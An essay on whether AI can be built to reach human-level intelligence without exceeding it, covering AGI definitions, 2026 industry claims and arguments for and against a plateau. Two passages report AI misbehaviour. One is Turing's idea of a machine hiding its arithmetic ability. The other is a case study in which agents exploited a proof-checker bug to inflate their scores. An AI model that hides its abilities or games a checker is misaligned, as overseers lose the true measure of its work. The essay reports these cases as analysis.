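# Whether AI can be built to match human intelligence without exceeding it

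## What "human level" means and what is being asked

Human-level artificial intelligence means AI that does intellectual work about as well as a person does. The question is whether anyone could build a system as capable as a person but no more capable, and much of the answer depends on what "as capable as a person" means. The difficulty of defining this goes back at least to the British mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which proposed the test now named after him.

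Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. He considered the objection that the interrogator could simply set some sums, and the machine "would be unmasked because of its deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes chosen to confuse the interrogator. The paper appears to include an example. When asked to add 34957 to 70764, the machine waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing also noted that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would immediately give away a man pretending to be the machine.

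Matching a person in the game therefore already meant hiding an ability, because the machine could still do the arithmetic. A system described as "no more capable than a person" may lack the greater ability, or may have it and not show it. For anyone worried about what a system might do, only lacking the ability is a real limit, since a system could still use an ability it hides.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questions. He specified who would judge, what the task was and how long it would last. "Human level" likewise needs to be defined as performance equal to that of a stated group of people, on stated tasks, under stated conditions. A system that beats the median adult on a law exam may still fall well below the median lawyer, and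 both adults and lawyers may score higher if they can consult a library. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing an AI system with a sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and who take the same tests with the same instructions and access to the same tools. Researchers call the measured performance of such a sample the human baseline.

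### Where the term AGI comes from

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that can replace human intelligence in essentially any operation. Shane Legg, one of Burnell's co-authors, coined the term again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's paper, as a title for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. That book described AGI as a system that has some self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied problems, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown when it was built.

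Neither description sets an upper limit. Gubrud's includes systems that surpass the brain, and the book's makes no comparison with people. The omission may have been deliberate, since the early users of the term fully expected machines to surpass people, as the science journalist George Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026). "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told him. Musser also separates generality, the breadth of what a system can do, from level, how well it does it. The term AGI tends to blur the two. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general but barely articulate, which is why Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford could argue in 2023 that AGI had already arrived.

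More recent definitions do specify a level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, uses AGI for a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, and more concretely for one that reaches the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It compares systems with people as they are today, because better tools and education would otherwise keep raising the standard. The paper adds that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start, since current models are already superhuman in many respects. This definition sets a minimum but no maximum, so a system can meet it by being ordinary at its worst tasks and far beyond any person at its best ones, and nobody would describe that system as "no more capable than a person".

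The same paper defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that would reliably outperform a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The ASI would also have to do this in a tenth of the time or less. The definition specifies 2010 because people with unlimited future technology could build an ASI and hand it the problem. A system that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would fall in the wide gap between the paper's two definitions. Someone who predicts that AI will "stop at human level" could mean the level of the median person, the expert, or anything short of a large research organisation.

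Behind both definitions stands a measure of intelligence that Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the system, μ runs over all computable tasks, V is the system's expected reward on a task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so that simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can compute this sum exactly, and Genewein and colleagues take from it the idea that intelligence forms a continuum rather than using it literally. No term in the formula refers to people, so human level on this scale is whatever score a person would get.

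### How developers make a model, and how people use it

Developers build today's leading systems around a large language model, a network with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model processes enormous amounts of data, most of it made by people, and predicts the next word at each point in a text. An algorithm then adjusts the settings slightly to make the word that came next more probable. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar and, as Musser notes, a considerable amount about the world.

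A later stage is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores each result (the program passes its tests or it doesn't), and the algorithm makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. This requires a way to score results but no human examples. Genewein and colleagues mention training on data that systems generate themselves, in simulation or in the real world, as a possible way around a shortage of good human data. Neither stage has a built-in setting for the level of ability. The algorithm always favors better predictions in pre-training and better results in reinforcement learning.

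A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, but what it can do still depends on how people run it. It depends partly on inference compute, the computation spent each time someone uses the model. An operator can let the model write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers, or run many attempts in parallel and keep the best. It also depends on the harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including the harness, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and its parts may be hard to separate. They concede that the same model then counts as more intelligent when it has a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. A claim that a model is "at human level" therefore needs to include how much computation the model used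 and what software surrounded it.

### What it would mean to stop there

Three separate questions follow. The first is whether anyone can define the target by naming the people, tasks and conditions that a system should match. The second is whether developers can train a system to reach that target without exceeding it. The third is whether AI would then stay at that level, which concerns both the individual system and the whole field. Users may give the system more inference compute and a better harness, and a rival may build something stronger soon afterwards. Success on one question does not guarantee success on the others, since a developer could define a level precisely and hit it exactly, and the field could still move past it within the year.

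"Stopping" at human level is easier to define by comparing ability with the resources that go into it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms. They stress that each factor is uncertain. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of ability, ability rises linearly over time. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it rises exponentially. In both cases, ability would pass the human level without slowing, and people would experience that level only as a passing moment.

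In a slow stretch, ability keeps rising, but each gain takes more time or resources than before. A lasting stop requires that effective compute stops growing, that extra compute stops improving ability at about human level, or that people keep preventing further increases. A slow stretch can look exactly like a lasting stop while it is happening, so a year or two of flat results would not be enough to tell them apart.

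Even if AI systems stopped becoming more able, they could still become cheaper to run and more numerous. Genewein and colleagues conservatively assume that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Developers could then run many exact copies of a system as able as one person, all working in parallel. Whether AI would still count as having stopped at human level depends on whether it is compared with a person or an organisation.

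### The claims of September 2026

These ambiguities became a matter of public dispute when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press conference, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI at about this time, and that "it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared outright that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration that year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Both men have a commercial interest, since Brockman's company sells the model and Huang's sells the chips.

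*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, an association that runs a conference and a journal on the subject, found that neither of them gave a definition, a test or a threshold. It added that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, though individual researchers have proposed some. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, answered Huang by pointing to ten varied tasks that he and Miles Brundage had set out earlier, with success on eight counting as strong evidence of generality. The choice of tasks is open to dispute, but the proposal does give a test and a threshold.

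OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so a system that exactly matched people would not qualify. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the magazine Information Age, in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that this wording involves a value judgement about which work matters. She also questioned OpenAI's other formula, "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions and with what tools. Anyone who claims that a system is at human level has to answer more or less the same questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not long before called AGI a poorly defined and irrelevant marketing term.

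The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind a test on which Astra had done strikingly well, said it saw meaningful progress but was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its president, Greg Kamradt, recalled that the foundation had said the same about top scores when it launched the test. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, predicted, without giving an example, that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it lacked a creative spark and did nothing he could not do himself, only faster. That is an odd objection to a claim of *human-level* AI, because a system that can do what Goertzel does, and faster, is already well above the median person. Johnson's position is perhaps the most careful. She did not accept that Astra had reached AGI because no definition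 was stable enough to judge it by, a reason that would also undercut a confident denial.

Later statements did not settle the matter. In October, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, described AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain and put it two to three years away, in a Mint profile titled *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. His definition requires all human capabilities, while the one from Genewein and colleagues requires most. By his definition, AGI had plainly not arrived. In December 2025 he had estimated that it was five to ten years away, Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The same article lists abilities he said in April were still missing, including continued learning from new experience, better memory and more consistent reasoning.

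*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that by late November a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude had produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis's successor as head of Google DeepMind, still spoke of AGI as an ambition in an interview summarised on 30 November in Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. The next day Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's coming models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Taken literally, that would put them above every living person, but Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) does not report him claiming that AGI had arrived.

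## Two forecasts: AI passes human level, or levels off near it

Researchers who think AI can reach human level disagree about how fast it will improve around that point. Many expect it to keep improving at much the same pace and pass human level. Others expect progress to slow sharply near human level, because people write the data that systems learn from, judge the results and devise the algorithms. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately stops AI at that level.

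### Why AI might pass human level

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI would pass human level. In a TED talk the next year, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he told the audience that "the train doesn't stop at Humanville Station." He said that years of hard work might produce AI at the level of a mouse, many more years a chimpanzee, and more years still a "village idiot", but that a few moments later AI would be past Ed Witten, a leading theoretical physicist.

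The image reflects the idea that AI progress has no particular reason to stop at human ability. Human ability is the level evolution had reached when people started building computers, and no known law of physics or computation makes the next step up harder than the one before. Suppose AI progress must stall somewhere on a long scale of ability, and the range from the least to the most able adult covers a fiftieth of that scale. If progress is equally likely to stall at any point on the scale, the chance that it stalls within the human range is one in fifty.

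The fraction is made up, but the calculation shows that the argument works only if the human stretch is short and the point where AI stalls has nothing to do with people. Those who expect AI to pass human level have argued mostly about the length of the stretch, while those who expect it to level off have argued mostly that the stalling point does depend on people.

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that human intelligence spans only a small part of the possible range. In everyday life, he wrote, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He drew a second scale on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. He reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot have the same kind of brain, with a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus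 and a cerebellum, and differ at most by small genetic "engine tweaks". When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

Neither of them had a measurement, and shared anatomy is weak support for Yudkowsky's drawing. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that human and chimpanzee brains also look very similar on the inside, and that the main difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Yet of the two species, only humans have been to the moon. If such a modest difference in design can produce such a large difference in ability, the village idiot and Einstein could have nearly identical brains and still differ greatly in what they can do.

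The chimpanzee comparison also supports the case for AI passing human level, because it suggests that enlarging the same basic design can make a system much more capable. The supplement compares this to a nuclear reaction, which dies out when each neutron releases slightly less than one further neutron on average and runs away when it releases slightly more. AI models grow by much more than a factor of four. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion adjustable settings, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4, released four years later, about 1.8 trillion. But the supplement concedes that nobody knows where any threshold lies for AI. The missing step might be a model three or four times larger, or an entirely new design and a decade of research.

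#### Room above the brain

Another argument is that the brain is unlikely to be the best possible thinking machine. Bostrom said in the same talk that a brain has to fit inside a skull, whereas a computer can be as large as a warehouse. Nerve fibres carry signals at about 150 metres a second at most, roughly half a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky adds in his essay that evolution fitted people to hunt deer and argue over their share of the meat, and that it is remarkable that such a brain can be repurposed for physics. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration and trillions of firing synapses. If an important insight takes five minutes, a month of sixteen-hour days would allow 5,760 of them, far more than anyone has.

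Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow with more computing power. A digital system can take in and produce information very fast, and current language models can read several books in seconds. Extra computing power speeds up its internal processing by running steps faster or in parallel. Its working memory can be much larger than a person's, and it can memorise large parts of the internet. It can move to better hardware, perhaps even while running. Its operators can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause or restore it at will. Many copies can also share their experience directly, without having to teach it to one another in words.

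Because of these advantages, Genewein and colleagues think AI probably won't level off near human level, at least if one counts what groups of AI systems can do together. That condition matters because exact copying and shared experience make a group more capable without necessarily letting any one member solve problems it couldn't solve before. The paper also reports N. Lawrence's counterargument that the brain's slow input and output is an advantage. Because people can exchange so little information, they have to form compact, deep ideas of the world and of each other, which a machine that can take in everything may never need to do. Training on human writing seems to pass on some of those ideas, but it is unclear whether it passes on enough.

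#### Chalmers's argument

Even plenty of room above human level would not show that anyone can build a system to occupy it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to supply that step, and he wrote the argument out in premises so that critics would have to say which one they reject. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. In paraphrase:

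1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will exist within centuries, or a little longer.

Every line of the argument applies only if no "defeater" intervenes. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. Deliberately stopping at human level would therefore not refute the argument.

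Chalmers supports premise 1 by pointing out that the brain appears to be a machine, which people could eventually simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Premise 3 depends on AI improving AI, which is a separate dispute. Whether AI will stop at human level depends on premise 2, which Chalmers supports with the idea of an *extendible* method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He argues that human-level AI will come from an extendible method, that people will soon be able to extend that method, and that extending it will yield AI+. He thinks the last two steps follow from the definition of "extendible", so his case for premise 2 depends mainly on the claim that human-level AI will come from such a method.

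Some methods are not extendible in this sense. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at conceiving babies does not make them more intelligent. Beyond a certain point, making a brain simulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent either. Chalmers expects that brain simulation would still help, because researchers could modify a simulated brain, run it faster or study it for clues to a better method. Machine learning seems extendible to him, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems are built with machine learning, which supports his view on this point.

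The definition doesn't specify how far a method can be extended. AI starts at the level of the average person and AI+ begins above the ablest, so a method that people could improve only a little might produce AI as capable as a good graduate student but never reach AI+. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered in a later reply to commentators that premise 2 needs only a "small finite extendibility". That is true if the distance from the average person to the ablest is small for that method, and here his argument relies on the same short distance that Yudkowsky drew. "Within decades" is also a loose limit, since AI could stay at the level of an average person for fifteen years without contradicting premise 2.

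Chalmers considered the possibility that human intelligence is at a limit, or that the human ability to create intelligence stops at exactly the human level, but he saw little initial plausibility in either idea. McDermott, though a sceptic, agreed that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. So hardly anyone in this debate defends an absolute ceiling at human level, and anyone making a serious case for levelling off has to explain why the methods people actually use would become less effective near that level.

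### Why AI might level off near human level

The simplest explanation for why AI might level off near human level is that models learn from human writing, which gives them examples of everything that people know how to do and have written down. Once a model has absorbed these, no text exists that shows the next step. On this view, recent progress has been fast because models are catching up to what people already know, so its speed is a poor guide to how fast they would advance beyond human level. Similarly, a student can learn in a year mathematics that took three centuries to work out, but nobody expects the same student to produce the next three centuries of mathematics in another year.

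A related worry is a shortage of useful new text. Genewein and colleagues call it undeniable that models are growing faster than the supply, and they cite an estimate that good text will run out later this decade. Repeatedly training a model on its own unprocessed output can make the model worse, although output that developers first improve or filter may help. But a shortage of text would slow a model whether it was below human level or above it. Only a limit on what human data can teach would be a reason to expect AI to level off near human level in particular.

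#### Imitation and prediction

Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that learning to predict internet text need not limit a model to human intelligence, because text can be harder to predict than it was to write. He suggests that somewhere online there is probably a list that gives, on each line, the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right meets the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows. If the line begins with 8633, the model has to work out 89 and 97. For very long numbers, no known method does this in reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Similarly, predicting the results section of a scientific paper from its methods section can take knowledge that the researchers lacked until they ran the experiment.

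This removes one argument for a ceiling, but it doesn't show that models will get past human level. A training task can be far harder than anything the learner will ever manage, as the long numbers illustrate. People also try all their lives to predict things they will never predict well. Yudkowsky describes the model's task as recovering the thoughts behind a text, which is only their shadow. Connor Blake, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that text holds enough information for this, because language is imprecise and writers often misunderstand what they write about. The difficulty of the task doesn't determine how much ability a model can extract from text, which depends on the text and the training method.

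A model that predicts text well may also be more capable than its output shows. Given the first half of a mediocre essay, it will write a mediocre second half, because that is the likeliest continuation. It could in principle learn more than any of its sources contained and still produce ordinary human text until further training or a better prompt revealed the extra ability. Flat performance from a model that has only been through pre-training is therefore poor evidence that its ability has levelled off.

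A model that only imitates people can still outperform them if they make different mistakes. Suppose three people each answer 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority answer is then right 78.4 per cent of the time, so a model that learned to give the most common answer would do better than any of the three. The gain shrinks as their errors overlap more, and it disappears when they all get the same questions wrong.

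#### The abstraction barrier

Some gaps are common to everyone, because at any date there are concepts that nobody has thought of yet. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that such gaps could stop AI near human level. His hypothesis, which Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, is that systems trained mainly on the products of human thought may be unable to get beyond the concepts those products contain. Lerchner thinks that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, and that discovering them takes an "experiencing agent" that connects symbols to physical reality and back again.

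The paper illustrates the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. The text would include no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. Today's models get concepts such as force and causality from people, who worked them out over millennia by observing the world and testing their ideas against it. If they are right, the rapid rise in test scores would show mastery of what people already understand, and would be little evidence of how fast AI could go further.

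The example is persuasive, but it compares a model that can only read with people who could also observe and experiment. People did not get from pre-Newtonian knowledge to general relativity by reasoning from their reading alone. Between Newton's *Principia* in 1687 and Einstein's completed theory in 1915, generations of researchers had telescopes, laboratories and colleagues. A fairer experiment would give the model instruments, or at least a way to request observations, and a great deal of time. If it then failed where people had succeeded, that would be strong evidence for the barrier. If it failed only when limited to existing texts, it would have done no worse than a scholar with the same limit.

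The strength of the barrier also depends on what "experiencing" means. If a machine that acts on the world through sensors and tools counts as an experiencing agent, the barrier is an engineering problem. Genewein and colleagues suggest that interactive learning might address it, though progress would then be limited by how long experiments take, such as the time a chemical reaction needs. If the word means conscious experience, the barrier is much harder to overcome, but its defenders need to explain why a system without consciousness could not form a concept that improves its predictions.

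Genewein and colleagues also mention that AI has produced a proof for a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and faster algorithms for multiplying matrices. These results show that a model can do more than repeat its training data. They don't refute Lerchner, because in each case people had already posed the problem using existing concepts. But his hypothesis doesn't quite predict human-level AI, because a system that could never invent anything like calculus, as Newton did, would fall short of the best people in that respect while far exceeding them in speed and memory.

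#### Judging work that people cannot match

Another difficulty is scoring the results. While a system is below human level, a developer can compare its answers with an expert's. Beyond that level, no expert has an answer to compare with, and people may be too slow, or simply unable, to judge what the system has done. Training needs frequent and accurate scores for general ability, and nobody knows how to produce them beyond the human range. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. They warn that it could stall progress, or that systems could learn to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of getting better at the task.

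The paper describes a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) that shows how that can happen. The experimenters had a group of AI agents prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference, with a program to check the proofs. When the problems became difficult, one agent found a bug that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheats. Judged by its scores alone, the group would have seemed to be solving harder and harder problems.

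Human level matters to the forecast because AI becomes harder to evaluate once people can no longer judge its work reliably. But judging work is often easier than doing it. A person who could never find a proof may be able to follow it, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line regardless of its author's ability. In a game such as chess, two systems can play each other and the rules decide who won, so the scores remain meaningful however strong the players become. Genewein and colleagues suggest using such contests to generate tests automatically. They also suggest measuring systems by open-ended achievements such as scientific progress, though this would give sparse and slow feedback. Evaluation is hardest in work such as long-term planning or political judgement, where good results may take years to appear and have many causes. AI could therefore pass people easily in mathematics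 and programming but level off in the work that people find hardest to judge.

#### The limits of the builders

AI progress might also slow near human level because people are doing the research, and perhaps they cannot design something more intelligent than themselves. If Martians much more intelligent than people were building AI, their progress might slow near the Martian level instead, and human level would have no significance for them. If the slowdown does depend on the builders' intelligence, human level is not an arbitrary point on the scale for human researchers. People also know that human intelligence is possible and have billions of working examples to learn from, but they have no example of anything more intelligent.

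Igor Aleksander made a similar case in response to Chalmers, arguing that people would need complete knowledge of themselves and a complete psychology of thinking before they could design a system more intelligent than humans. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution don't require such self-knowledge and can take quite different routes from the one that led to human intelligence. Chalmers seems to be right about this, since developers don't write a model's abilities into it by hand, and the people who write the best chess programs cannot beat them.

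A more modest version of the argument is only that research gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues (2020) that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But chips have no human level, so the estimate is evidence that progress gets harder in general and gives no reason to expect particular difficulty at human level. Any limit that comes from human researchers also weakens as AI systems take over the research.

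#### Groups of human-level systems

If one of these limits holds a single system at about the level of a capable person, a group of such systems could still exceed that level. Genewein and colleagues accept that the abstraction barrier could cap individual systems but think that a large collective might still reach superintelligence. Chalmers made a comparable point about speed in his reply. Even if no way of thinking is better than the human one, he argued, a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond any person.

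How much a group gains depends on the task and on its members. Genewein and colleagues attribute the success of human organisations to working in parallel and combining different specialists. Copies of one model can work in parallel, but how much they gain from combining their efforts is an open question, because they start with the same knowledge and blind spots. In the voting example, three identical copies would make the same mistakes, so the majority would still be right only 70 per cent of the time. A thousand copies could search a thousand places for a new drug, but if progress depended on an idea that none of them could form, adding another thousand might not help. Both forecasts could therefore come true, if individual systems level off while organisations made of them move well past any human organisation on work that divides easily.

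### What would tell the forecasts apart

The most direct evidence would be how much ability each tenfold increase in effective compute adds. If AI is going to level off near human level, that gain should drop as systems approach the best people and stay lower as compute keeps growing. If AI is going to pass human level, there should be no such drop at that point. Researchers need tests on which systems can score well above the best humans. On a test where experts score 95 out of 100, every system will seem to level off near human level because only five points remain above the expert score.

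Comparing progress across many tasks would reveal more than the curve for any single task. People are poor at mental arithmetic and very good at recognising faces, so human level is harder for a machine to reach in some tasks than in others. If progress on many unrelated tasks slows close to human level, the cause is probably something human, such as the data or the judges. If the slowdowns are scattered, some well below human level and others far above it, they look like ordinary diminishing returns, and Bostrom's argument stands.

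Each explanation for levelling off also implies a different pattern of progress. If human data sets the limit, progress should slow near human level in work that systems learn mainly from human examples, but continue where they learn by trial and error with a reliable score. If evaluation sets the limit, better methods of judging should restart progress without new human data. If the limit is the human researchers who build AI, progress should speed up as AI does more of the research. If progress stayed slow under all of these conditions, people who expect AI to pass human level would find the slowdown much harder to explain.

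The abstraction barrier needs a separate test, because high scores on problems set by people cannot show whether it exists. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before a chosen date, let it request experiments, and see whether it arrives at concepts that people introduced later. They would have to keep later knowledge out of both the training data and the answers to its requests, because even one later textbook could reveal those concepts. Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence against the barrier would be a concept that an AI system formed without help and that scientists adopted because it predicted things their existing concepts could not.

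## The view that there is no single human level to match

Both forecasts treat human level as a point on a scale, which AI either passes or stalls near. Other writers doubt that the point exists. They accept that human performance on a particular task is measurable, but deny that the measurements add up to one level at which a system could stop. If they are right, a plan to build an AI that matches human intelligence without exceeding it has no definite target.

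### Which people, which tasks, which conditions

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter with Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's. Google DeepMind's requires a system to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while Microsoft's describes AI that can match human performance at all tasks. Fletcher and Khan point out that "humans" in each definition could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average over everybody, or many people together.

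Nobody is the world's best at both chess and surgery, so a system that matched the best person at every task would be more capable than any individual. About half of all adults reach the median on any one task, and if skills at ten tasks were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would reach it on all ten. Skills tend to go together, so the real share is higher, but a system at the median on everything would still be unusually well rounded for a person.

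Chess shows how the verdict changes with each choice, because players have numerical ratings that predict results. Under the usual formula, a player rated $R_A$ can expect this many points per game against one rated $R_B$, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth half:

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A chess program rated 2,000 would beat the median adult, who hardly plays, in practically every game. It would average about 0.95 points a game against a club player rated 1,500, but only about 0.01 against someone rated 2,800, roughly the level of the strongest players in the world.

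Even with the club player as the standard, whether the program matches them depends on the task. The program plays better, but it may be unable to explain to a beginner why a move was bad, which the club player can do. The conditions matter just as much. With three days for each move instead of a few minutes, the club player would probably do better, and with a stronger chess program on a phone they would win. If the program used $1,000 of computing power per move, few people would say it matched a club player who plays for free.

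Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, but Fletcher and Khan argue that people show their intelligence most clearly when goals conflict, information is partial and norms are ambiguous. Tests, they say, mostly reward performance on well-specified tasks. They conclude that human-level intelligence is neither a neutral target nor a single threshold. Messy tasks are harder to score, which makes the human level on them uncertain but doesn't show that there isn't one.

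### The jagged profile

Even after a developer has settled which people to compare an AI system with, and under what conditions, the system's abilities vary widely relative to theirs. Researchers call such a profile jagged. A Google DeepMind model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, yet the same kind of model still made mistakes in elementary mathematics, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). Hassabis regards this unevenness as a fault that developers must fix before reaching AGI. Genewein and colleagues caution that progress may also be jagged, even if average performance across all possible tasks rises smoothly.

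To see what this means for matching people, suppose a system has five abilities and the median adult scores 100 on each.

| Ability | At present | Weakest raised to 100 | Strongest lowered to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1,000 | 100 |
| B | 250 | 625 | 62.5 |
| C | 180 | 450 | 45 |
| D | 110 | 275 | 27.5 |
| E | 40 | 100 | 10 |

If the developer improves the whole system until its weakest ability reaches 100, the median adult's score, every score rises 2.5-fold and the strongest ability reaches ten times the adult's level. If the developer instead scales the system down until no score exceeds 100, its weakest ability falls to a tenth of the adult's. No single multiplier brings every score to 100, because multiplying them all by the same number still leaves the strongest ten times as high as the weakest.

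This calculation assumes that abilities can be measured on a ratio scale, on which 400 means four times as good as 100. Pages translated per hour fit such a scale, but chess ratings have no true zero, so a player rated 2,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,000. The calculation also assumes that all the abilities rise together. If a developer managed to improve only the weakest, the scores would be 400, 250, 180, 110 and 100. The overshoot would be smaller, but the system would still exceed the median adult in four of the five abilities.

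Jaggedness also means that a system can meet one definition well before another, even if the two once seemed interchangeable. The imaginary system already beats the median adult on most of its abilities, as Google DeepMind's wording requires, but it won't meet Microsoft's "all" until the 2.5-fold improvement. If every ability grew by half each year, the two dates would be a little over two years apart. Toner argues in *The term “AGI” is almost useless at this point* that if AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. Because its abilities are so jagged, the dates could be far apart.

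### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, went further on a podcast in December 2025. He said that general intelligence does not exist, because the phrase really means human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the memory to explore a large tree of possible moves.

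Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, so in theory it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

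LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious. They consider Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, good at chess only by human standards, because a program that plays much better is not particularly difficult to write. In their view, human intelligence seems general to people because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

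The two sides are partly describing different things. Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun about what people manage with the resources they have. Hassabis may well be right that people are extremely general, but only the second is much use to a developer deciding how capable a matching system should be. An ordinary laptop with the right program, unlimited memory and unlimited time could also compute anything computable, so this kind of generality cannot distinguish a novice from an expert.

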